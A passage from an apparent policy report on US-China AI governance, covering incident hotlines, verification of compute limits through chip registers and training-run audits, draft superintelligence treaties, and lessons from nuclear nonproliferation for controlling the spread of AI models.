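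### What happened to earlier hotlines

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, has compared the idea to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that line in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Despite its name, it carried coded text messages. During the 1967 Six-Day War in the Middle East, Soviet and American leaders used it to keep their forces from misreading each other's movements.

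China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998, but it has not always been dependable. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not take his call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew landed on the island, and for hours American diplomats couldn't get senior Chinese officials to answer.

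The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up their own telephone link. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Other exchanges have helped. In late 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart that October and again in January 2021 to assure him that none was coming. An AI incident channel would have to provide very similar reassurance.

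The failures were mostly political rather than technical. Chinese officials may not be free to speak until their leaders have settled on a position. Beijing has also tended to treat contact as a sign of good relations and to withdraw it when angry. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended several military and civilian exchanges, including talks on climate change. Some Chinese strategists also worry that the United States would act more boldly near China's coast if it could count on a hotline call to contain an accident.

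That last worry applies less to AI. Neither country gains much from another accident like the one at Hugging Face, and the country whose model caused it would usually be the one that had to explain it. A channel that technical staff used every week, for minor notices as well as major ones, would also be harder to suspend than a hotline used only in emergencies. But China's response to Pelosi's visit shows that routine contacts can be cut off too. The channel might be most needed, and least likely to work, if an AI accident happened during a crisis over Taiwan.

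### How inspectors could check a limit

To slow the race itself, the two countries would have to limit something that each can measure in the other. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check such limits, from satellite images and whistleblowers to inspections of data centres and chip factories. Most depend on advanced AI needing many specialised chips, which few factories can make.

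A chip count would start at those factories. Each chip would go into a register with a serial number, an owner and a location, and inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a country declared a million chips but moved 10,000 of them, or 1%, to a secret site. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from the register and asked to see them, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

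Sampling works well against chips that disappear from the register, but it can't find chips that were never on it. A country might have made chips in secret, smuggled them in or bought them before the register began. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to reconstruct years of sales.

Governments could also declare their data centres. With cooling and other equipment, 290,000 H100 chips would need roughly 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city. But 10,000 would need only about 14 megawatts, as a large factory or ordinary commercial data centre might. Satellite images and electricity records can therefore reveal the biggest projects much more reliably than small secret ones.

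Inspectors at a declared site could count its chips and see how they are cabled together. Training a large model usually requires fast links between thousands of chips, while a company can answer customers' questions with much smaller groups. An agreement could allow only slow links between groups of chips, which would make large training runs difficult but let existing services continue.

The most direct check is to monitor the training itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this:

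1. Each chip occasionally saves a small record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors collect records from a random sample of chips.
4. They check that the developer's account explains those records, by repeating short parts of the run and comparing the results.

If a developer had left a large training run out of its account, some of the sampled chips would contain records that matched nothing in the account. Inspectors could compare the records with the account on computers at the developer's site, so the full model would never have to leave.

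Parts of this scheme would require new features in chips, and nobody has tried it between two rival states. Developers also spend much more of their compute on reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of that computation looks like answering customers, so slow links and low chip usage would be weaker evidence that chips aren't being used for training than they once were.

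### How long a limit would hold

Suppose the two countries banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip could plausibly do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a developer would need about 290,000 chips to finish the largest permitted run in 100 days. A developer with only 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years.

A fixed limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If this efficiency triples each year, which is close to what Epoch AI has estimated for language models, training a model as capable as one at the limit would take a third as many operations each year.

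| Years after the agreement | Chips needed to match the original run in 100 days | Time needed with 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 96,000 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 32,000 | 11 months |
| 3 | 10,700 | 107 days |
| 4 | 3,600 | 36 days |

After three years, about 10,700 chips would be enough, and a run on them would use only a twenty-seventh of the permitted operations. A country could therefore gain the capability the agreement was meant to prevent without hiding anything or breaking the limit.

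The table also shows that a cheater could finish sooner by delaying its training. With 10,000 hidden chips, a country that began training on the first day would need almost eight years. If it spent two years developing better methods first, it could do the training in 11 months and finish in less than three years. Finding no secret training in the first two years would therefore give inspectors very little evidence that the country was complying.

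A limit on operations can last only if governments keep lowering it or slow the research that makes training more efficient. If they keep lowering it, inspectors must look for smaller hidden programmes each year. Slowing the research means monitoring people and ideas, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. If governments do neither, the limit in the example lasts roughly two or three years, and less if AI systems speed up research.

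The same calculation supports acting early. At the start of the example, a forbidden run needs about 1.5% of all the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025, which would be hard to conceal, but four years later it needs less than 0.02%.

### Three proposals

The most detailed plan of this kind is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue. People could keep using existing AI systems.

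The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities. Using the example's figures, 290 chips could reach the ban's threshold in 100 days, while an undeclared group of 16 would need almost five years. Training GPT-4 probably took about twenty times as much computing as the ban would allow.

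Such low limits leave a large margin of safety, but more efficient training methods would shrink it. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years 16 chips could produce in about ten weeks what had once taken them five years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The limits depend on this ban to remain effective, but it is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better training method with a notebook and a few chips.

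*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to slow AI development without halting it. His Plan A assumes that governments are willing to make a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race. They might then spread the development of very powerful AI over about ten years and put much more effort into security and safety. This would give governments more of the benefits of AI than a halt would, which could make it easier to accept. But it would be harder to police, because inspectors would have to tell approved from forbidden development instead of looking for any large training run.

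As a less demanding first step, the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that governments commit now to holding an international convention once AI reaches an agreed threshold, and negotiate the necessary treaties there. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away would give up almost nothing by agreeing. By the time the convention met, governments would also have some idea of what the technology could do, which would help them avoid a treaty against the wrong danger.

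The drawback is that negotiations would start when the least time was left and the leading country had the most to lose by stopping. Someone would also have to decide when AI had reached the threshold, and the laboratories with the best evidence would have reasons to hide it. A convention would work much better if governments had already set up ways to check compliance, since they could hardly count 20 million chips in the few months they might have.

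### Whether the chance is closing

The institute that drafted the treaty thinks it could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Other trends could also weaken it. More unregistered chips enter service every month. The supply of advanced chips now depends on TSMC and a few other companies, so a handful of governments could monitor it. If China builds a complete supply chain of its own, a register would need full Chinese cooperation from the start. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chip supply chain, but he also noted that they were ordering few American H200 chips while they tried.

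According to VOA, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

Washington and Beijing may be becoming more willing to accept checks on AI, even as those checks become harder to carry out. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, but two months later he announced joint ones with Xi. The Hugging Face attack happened only in July. A few more accidents could persuade both governments to accept checks they would refuse today. But waiting for an accident is risky, because the one that changes their minds might be much worse, and by then inspectors would have to find more chips and smaller projects.

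Governments could prepare for either possibility without agreeing on any limit. They could begin recording chip sales, fund research on monitoring methods and let their experts test those methods together. These steps would shorten the time between deciding to have a treaty and carrying out the first inspection, without slowing any laboratory.

### Intrusion, cheating and will

Inspections would give each country a close look at some of its rival's most valuable technology. Inspectors who see how a laboratory trains its models might learn how to copy them, and a country that knows where all its rival's data centres are would also know where to aim missiles. Chinese officials might find this intolerable, and so might American companies that are trying to keep Chinese spies out.

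Shavit's scheme answers part of this objection, because inspectors would learn whether a run broke the rules without taking away the model or the data. But they would still learn where the chips are and roughly what each site does. Military data centres are a harder case. The armed forces would probably oppose an agreement that included them, but if they were exempt, each side would suspect the other of training forbidden models there. The two countries might have to begin with commercial sites and accept that the first checks would be incomplete.

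An incomplete check can still discourage cheating. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies together had a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project. The patient cheater in the example needs about three years, so it would have about a 66% chance of being caught before the project was finished. If the only penalty was the end of the agreement, it might take the risk, since it would have a head start in the race that followed. That head start would be worth much less if the other side had kept its chips and researchers and could catch up quickly.

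A country that keeps its laboratories ready to resume work can respond quickly to cheating, but it can also quickly break out of the agreement itself. Aschenbrenner doubts treaties because of this danger. The danger is much smaller while a cheater would still need years to gain a decisive advantage, and it grows as models approach the point where a short sprint could be enough.

Neither government currently wants such a limit enough to test any of this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He added that China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Bessent told CNBC that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The draft treaty acknowledges that the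 political will for it doesn't yet exist.

Chinese advisers were also reluctant to slow AI development in early December. On 30 November, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had published essays calling for a more cautious approach. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, responded that development came first and that China shouldn't hold back its AI industry unnecessarily. He did favour restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought AI had already begun to improve itself, but he didn't want to slow development either.

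What these advisers accepted leaves more room for agreement. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. An incident channel first needs a domestic reporting rule of this kind. Gao's restriction on systems that change their own goals is also close to a ban on AI that designs its successors without human involvement. To check such a ban, inspectors would have to see how a laboratory does its research as well as how many chips it has.

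## What nuclear nonproliferation did, and which parts fit AI

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind anyone else. A third country could still build a dangerous AI system, and a terrorist group could still acquire one. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. They could deter each other, but neither wanted dozens of other governments to have the bomb. They turned to nonproliferation, which means rules, norms and controls that keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

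### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, divides countries into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections.

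In exchange, the countries without weapons keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The disarmament promise is less firm because nobody can measure good faith the way inspectors can measure whether a country has diverted uranium from a power station. NTI's *Understanding the Text of the Treaty* describes the duty to pursue disarmament as vague and without a clear timeline.

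The countries without weapons also make a bargain with each other, which BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* describes as a form of collective security. Brazil and Argentina, for example, ran competing nuclear programmes until they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals like these. In his model, the superpowers can get the rivals out of these dilemmas with a mix of threats and bribes.

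The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### Inspectors, suppliers and Resolution 1540

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries keep their promise. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the accounts. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras.

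Inspectors measure nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which they can't rule out a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 400-odd kilograms of Iranian uranium that inspectors lost track of in 2025 was enriched to about 60%, so it contained about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities.

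Even physical accounting has limits. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore have to measure the stock more often and monitor the pipes as well as the totals. Accounts also omit any material that a country never declared. Iraq ran its secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In response to this problem, the IAEA introduced an additional, voluntary agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium.

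Controls on suppliers came after the treaty. According to Gheorghe, a free market in nuclear technology emerged in the 1950s, with intense competition among sellers, and played a key role in India's programme. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will export and under what conditions. China joined in 2004.

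None of this was designed for terrorists or smugglers, who don't sign treaties. In 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export. This includes India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the resolution provides for no inspectors, so a country with weak police and porous borders can pass the required laws and still fail to stop smuggling.

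### Why there are only nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

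Three kinds of restraint contributed to this, though people often credit "the norm" against nuclear weapons. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and a state that violates it damages its reputation. A rule, such as the promise in the NPT, is a written duty that defines what counts as a violation. A technical obstacle, usually a lack of plutonium or enriched uranium, prevents a state from building a weapon even if it doesn't care about its reputation and has signed no treaty.

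Japan has tonnes of plutonium and excellent engineers, so no technical obstacle would keep it from building a bomb for long. It refrains because of the norm, the treaty and American protection. Pakistan broke no treaty by building a bomb, but it needed years to overcome the technical obstacle, partly by using centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from the Netherlands. North Korea left the treaty, ignored the norm and had a reactor that could produce plutonium.

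Scholars disagree about which restraint mattered most. Bell (2023) surveys research that gives much of the credit to American policy. The United States pressed allies such as West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and its threats of sanctions deterred other countries from starting. Etel Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics in *Nuclear Logics* (2007). She argues that governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from building a bomb. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many programmes failed because politicians managed their scientists badly.

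It is hard to tell how much the NPT itself achieved, because the countries most willing to sign were often those that least wanted a bomb. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of other measures. In the mid-1970s South Korea was trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. Washington put pressure on both countries, France dropped the sale, and South Korea ratified the treaty. South Korea therefore faced a treaty commitment, the loss of the plant and a threat from its ally, and it is unclear which alone would have been enough.

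An essay published by the Council on Foreign Relations describes the nonproliferation regime as voluntary national self-restriction, which countries accept because they feel safer with it, largely thanks to American power. That description fits Japan and South Korea better than Iran. For AI, the technical obstacle matters most because it stops the actors who care least about norms and rules.

### How rivals built it together

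The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The plan would have required the Soviet Union, then three years from its first nuclear test, to stop developing its own bomb.

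In the 1950s the superpowers did almost the opposite of nonproliferation. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller showing how each abandoned secrecy and shared nuclear technology with friendly countries. Soon afterwards the superpowers worked together to create the IAEA, which put safeguards on that assistance.

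According to *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015), the superpowers changed their minds about the spread of nuclear weapons after seeing what new arsenals did to their alliances. China turned against Moscow, and France, with its own bomb, left NATO's military command. A superpower loses influence over an ally that no longer needs its protection, so both superpowers gained from having fewer nuclear states, even among their allies.

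Coe and Vaynman describe the nonproliferation regime as a combination of a cartel and a grand bargain. The superpowers colluded to coerce countries that wouldn't comply, much as companies in a cartel keep newcomers out of their market. But they could coerce only a few countries, so the regime also had to offer most countries terms they would accept voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of collusion both in the negotiation of the treaty and in how the superpowers reacted to countries that didn't join or comply. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had doubted.

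In 1977, for example, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. At the time, both superpowers were expanding their own arsenals and supporting opposite sides in African wars.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a roundtable published by ISSF, thinks this account underrates two other causes: Moscow's particular fear of a West German bomb, and the near parity between the superpowers by the late 1960s, which left each vulnerable to the other. Mutual vulnerability was also necessary for the NPT according to the study on the Baruch Plan that Hatz cites. These explanations are compatible, because parity meant that neither superpower saw the treaty as a way for the other to stay ahead, and trouble with allies gave both a reason to want it.

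China's history shows how such a treaty looks to a country that is behind. In the 1960s Beijing denounced the NPT as a superpower plot to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and American officials believe China later gave Pakistan a bomb design. China joined the treaty only in 1992, when it was securely one of the five recognised nuclear powers and had more to lose if its neighbours acquired nuclear weapons.

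### What happened at the 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after American and Israeli air strikes started a war with Iran. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, like the conferences of 2015 and 2022.

The immediate dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that American diplomats insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and didn't put the document forward. He then asked for agreement on at least improving the review process, but Russia,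 China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Observers disagree about how much this matters. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, replies that blaming Iran hides the weakness of the draft itself. The draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. It had lost paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, apparently because Russia objected.

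The five recognised nuclear states quarrelled about each other's arsenals and about nuclear testing, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. The cartel that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore still protected its members' own weapons, but it had largely stopped working as a way to deal with Iran and North Korea. Petrovics (2026) warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that growing competition between the great powers is eroding the cooperation the whole system depends on.

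The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons is stronger than the conference's failure suggests. Members again expressed general support for the treaty, and a majority defeated an American attempt to delete support for the ban on nuclear tests. No new country has tested a bomb since North Korea in 2006, although two earlier conferences also failed. Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that verbal support remains strong but that governments have done little to act on it. The risk is that the norm outlasts the arms limits and inspections that make it worth obeying. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed in 2025, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) noted.

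Six months after the 2026 review conference, the divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful use remained, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*. The next conference isn't due until 2031. The research group NTI thinks the political conditions that made the treaty possible no longer exist, and that the treaty's norms and institutions would be extremely hard to rebuild. If so, anyone who wants a similar treaty for AI has to create it under conditions that might not produce the nuclear treaty today.

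### Which parts of the comparison hold

People compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons mainly because both need a scarce, expensive input. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Other parts of the comparison fit less well.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, from very few factories |
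| Amount needed | Fixed by physics, apart from small gains in design | Falls each year as methods improve |
| Detectability | Radiation and traces of material | Large data centres show up, but single chips and files don't |
| Civilian use | Narrow for weapon-grade material | Very wide, often on the same chips |
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Copying | Impossible, since each bomb needs its own material | Perfect and nearly free |

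The supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of uranium. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can make the most advanced machines for printing them. But a limit on chips weakens over time, because the computation needed for a given AI ability may fall by about two-thirds each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb will be about the same in 2040 as it is now.

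Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physics to tell a permitted object from a forbidden one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. No instrument can tell a permitted AI model from a forbidden one in this way. Researchers are trying to infer what a model might do from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that experts would yet accept the results as conclusive.

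Restrictions on chips do more economic harm than restrictions on weapon-grade uranium because chips have many more civilian uses. Very few hospitals or companies need weapon-grade uranium, so a near-total ban does little harm. The chips that could train a dangerous model are also used to answer customers' questions and help design medicines. A country that gave up these chips would lose far more than one that gave up enrichment.

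Governments owned the early bomb programmes and could negotiate about them directly. Advanced AI is largely developed by private companies, which a government that signs an AI treaty would first have to control. But companies can be easier to inspect than weapons laboratories, because they already deal with auditors, customers and courts, and much of what they do isn't a military secret.

The most serious flaw in the nuclear comparison is that AI models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte at eight bits per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

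Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium would leave the accounts 8 kilograms short, but no stocktaking would reveal that a thief had copied an AI model, because the original would still be there. Ten groups that divided the plutonium would each have too little for a bomb, whereas they could all have complete copies of the model. The stolen model is also a finished product, while a group with plutonium still has to design and build a weapon.

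The thief would need relatively few chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file and 16 would leave some memory for running it. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow groups of up to 16 such chips outside declared facilities. Controls on chips can therefore do much more to stop an outsider from training an advanced model than from using a stolen one. They could still limit the scale of misuse, because running thousands of copies at once would take far more chips.

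### Whether the United States and China share the interest

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China could cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists even while threatening each other's AI projects, since neither gains if terrorists acquire a model that helps them make a pathogen. They point out that after the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia out of self-preservation. They also think that treating American chips as dangerous material might encourage China to guard its own.

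An example with invented numbers shows when a shared danger is enough. Suppose each country can let a powerful model spread, for instance by releasing its weights. If only one country does this, it gains 3 in sales and influence, and its rival loses 3. If both do, these effects cancel out. Each release also harms each country by *h*, through crime, accidents and terrorism.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | If *h* = 1 | If *h* = 4 |
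|---|---|---|---|
| Neither releases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It releases alone | 3 − *h* | 2 | −1 |
| Its rival releases alone | −3 − *h* | −4 | −7 |
| Both release | −2*h* | −2 | −8 |

When *h* is above 3, each country does better by holding back, regardless of what the other does, so they hardly need an agreement. When *h* is below 3, each does better by releasing, but both end up worse off than if neither had, so both would gain from colluding to hold back. The superpowers were in a similar position in the 1950s, when each shared nuclear technology to win friends. They then lost control of those friends, which made sharing less attractive.

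The two countries may also expect different amounts of harm. Suppose Beijing puts *h* at 0.5 because it thinks terrorists would mostly attack Americans, while Washington puts it at 4. China would release and gain 2.5, while the United States would hold back and lose 7. Appeals to a common danger wouldn't change Beijing's mind, but China could agree to hold back in exchange for American restraint on some other issue. That restraint could be worth more than 2.5 to China, and the United States could lose less than 7 by offering it.

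For now, the gains from spreading AI models look large, particularly to China. Its companies release open-weight models that compete with more expensive American ones, and each foreign customer makes Chinese technology more influential. The harm is less certain and mostly in the future. Chinese advisers have said that development comes first, though some also support mandatory accident reporting.

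A bigger difference from the 1960s is that the United States treats China as a country to which AI capabilities shouldn't spread. Washington never asked Moscow to do without enriched uranium while asking for its help in keeping uranium from others. Beijing can reasonably suspect that a nonproliferation agreement would be another way to keep China behind, as Moscow suspected of the Baruch Plan. An agreement that covered only non-state actors and left both countries' laboratories alone would avoid most of that suspicion.

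Resolution 1540 is the easiest part of the nuclear regime to copy. The United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI, but neither would have to admit the other's inspectors. Each government would pass its own laws against helping criminals and terrorists acquire dangerous models, and would require laboratories to guard them. The leading AI developers are non-state actors, so the resolution would have to distinguish licensed companies from illegal ones. It would also have to settle whether a company may publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, a question on which the two governments have different interests.

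### Proposals for an AI bargain

The proposal closest to the NPT is "Chips for Peace", from the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in 1953. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of countries that make three commitments:

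- **Safety:** Each member regulates its most advanced AI developers to prevent catastrophes.
- **Sharing:** The countries that gain most from AI help the others to benefit, for example with subsidised access, computing capacity or cash.
- **Nonproliferation:** Members keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to make them, from countries outside the group.

The commitments are meant to support each other. Sharing gives countries a reason to accept regulation, and the limits on outsiders keep a careless country from undercutting the rest. Members would agree on common standards and write them into their own laws. Experts from a central organisation would check compliance, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence agencies. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips.

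O'Keefe warns that if the group gave a member chips and model weights, that member could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model on someone else's computers is safer because the owner can switch it off, but that also makes it less valuable to a government that fears dependence. Nuclear suppliers have a similar choice. The Soviet Union required its allies to return the used fuel from reactors it had supplied, so they got electricity without keeping the plutonium.

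The plan's main weakness is that its reward and punishment both depend on the group having something nobody else offers. O'Keefe saw in 2024 that China might offer technology with fewer conditions and was trying to build its own supply of chips. Since then, Chinese open-weight models have come within months of the best American ones. A country expelled from the group could download one, although it might struggle to get enough chips to use it widely.

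He leaves open whether China could join. Its membership would reduce the other members' leverage, but the agreement would then cover nearly all of the developers that matter. If China were excluded, the group would look like an alliance against it.

Others propose an "IAEA for AI", an idea that OpenAI's leaders endorsed in 2023. Such an agency would set safety standards, inspect large computing sites and help countries use AI safely. Most of the studies in Hatz's review express doubt that governments could simply copy the IAEA. Software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster than institutions do, and no AI disaster has yet united governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did. But according to one study in the review, inspectors could reduce the difficulty of their task to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled if they focus on chips and start preparing early.

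Starting early matters because the IAEA took a long time to become effective. The agreement that let inspectors look properly beyond declared sites came forty years after the agency was founded. An AI agency that developed at the same speed would reach that point in the 2060s.

Another proposal in Hatz's review, called "NPT+", relies less on intrusive inspections. It would allow some spread of advanced AI, with norms about its use and a system for sharing the benefits. It would work better with governments that care about their reputation than with the terrorists who worry Hendrycks and colleagues.

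### Why countries might refuse

A country without advanced AI would notice that the nuclear bargain has favoured the countries with weapons. India has long refused to sign the NPT because it divides countries into two classes, which one Indian foreign minister called "nuclear apartheid". AI policy has already produced similar divisions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into three groups, from close allies with almost no restrictions on buying chips to rivals that could buy hardly any (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, but many governments in the middle group were American partners, and they had seen how such a system might rank them.

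The promise of disarmament hasn't reassured countries either. More than half a century after the NPT took effect, the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and in 2026 they wouldn't agree to specific steps towards giving them up. An AI treaty would need a similar promise from the leading countries, but they are unlikely to delete their best models. They could more plausibly promise to limit future development and to give other countries access to the models they already have. A country could tell immediately whether it was getting that access, which is an advantage over disarmament.

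Enforcement also causes resentment. Iran belonged to the NPT when the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites, while North Korea left, built a bomb and has not been attacked. The United States says Iran had broken its obligations, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach. But a government deciding whether to admit AI inspectors might conclude that accepting inspections would not protect it from attack, and that the safest countries are those that get the forbidden capability before anyone can stop them.

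Finally, an AI treaty would have to define who counts as a "have". The NPT could use a date because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss and happens at a particular moment. AI has no such event, since abilities improve gradually and companies may keep their best models private. A country could also have excellent models but few chips, or many chips but only foreign models. If owning a capable model were enough, almost every country would be a "have", because anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model.

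A deadline could also do harm. If governments announced that only countries with a certain level of AI by 2028 would have special status, those just below it would have a strong reason to hurry and neglect safety. A treaty could avoid this by regulating activities instead of ranking countries. Any country that wanted to train a model above some level of danger would have to meet the same conditions. The United States and China would then have to accept the same inspections as everyone else, which the NPT doesn't require of the five recognised nuclear states.

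## How advanced AI capabilities spread, and who could misuse them

A treaty that regulated dangerous activities would still have to deal with people who get an AI capability without building it. Someone can get an advanced AI capability by training a model, copying a finished one or paying to use someone else's. These routes differ in what the recipient gets and whether the owner can take it back.

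| Route | What the recipient gets | What it still needs | Can the owner cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Lasting computing power | Engineers, data, electricity | No |
| Rented chips abroad | Temporary computing power | Engineers, data | Yes, if it knows who the customer is |
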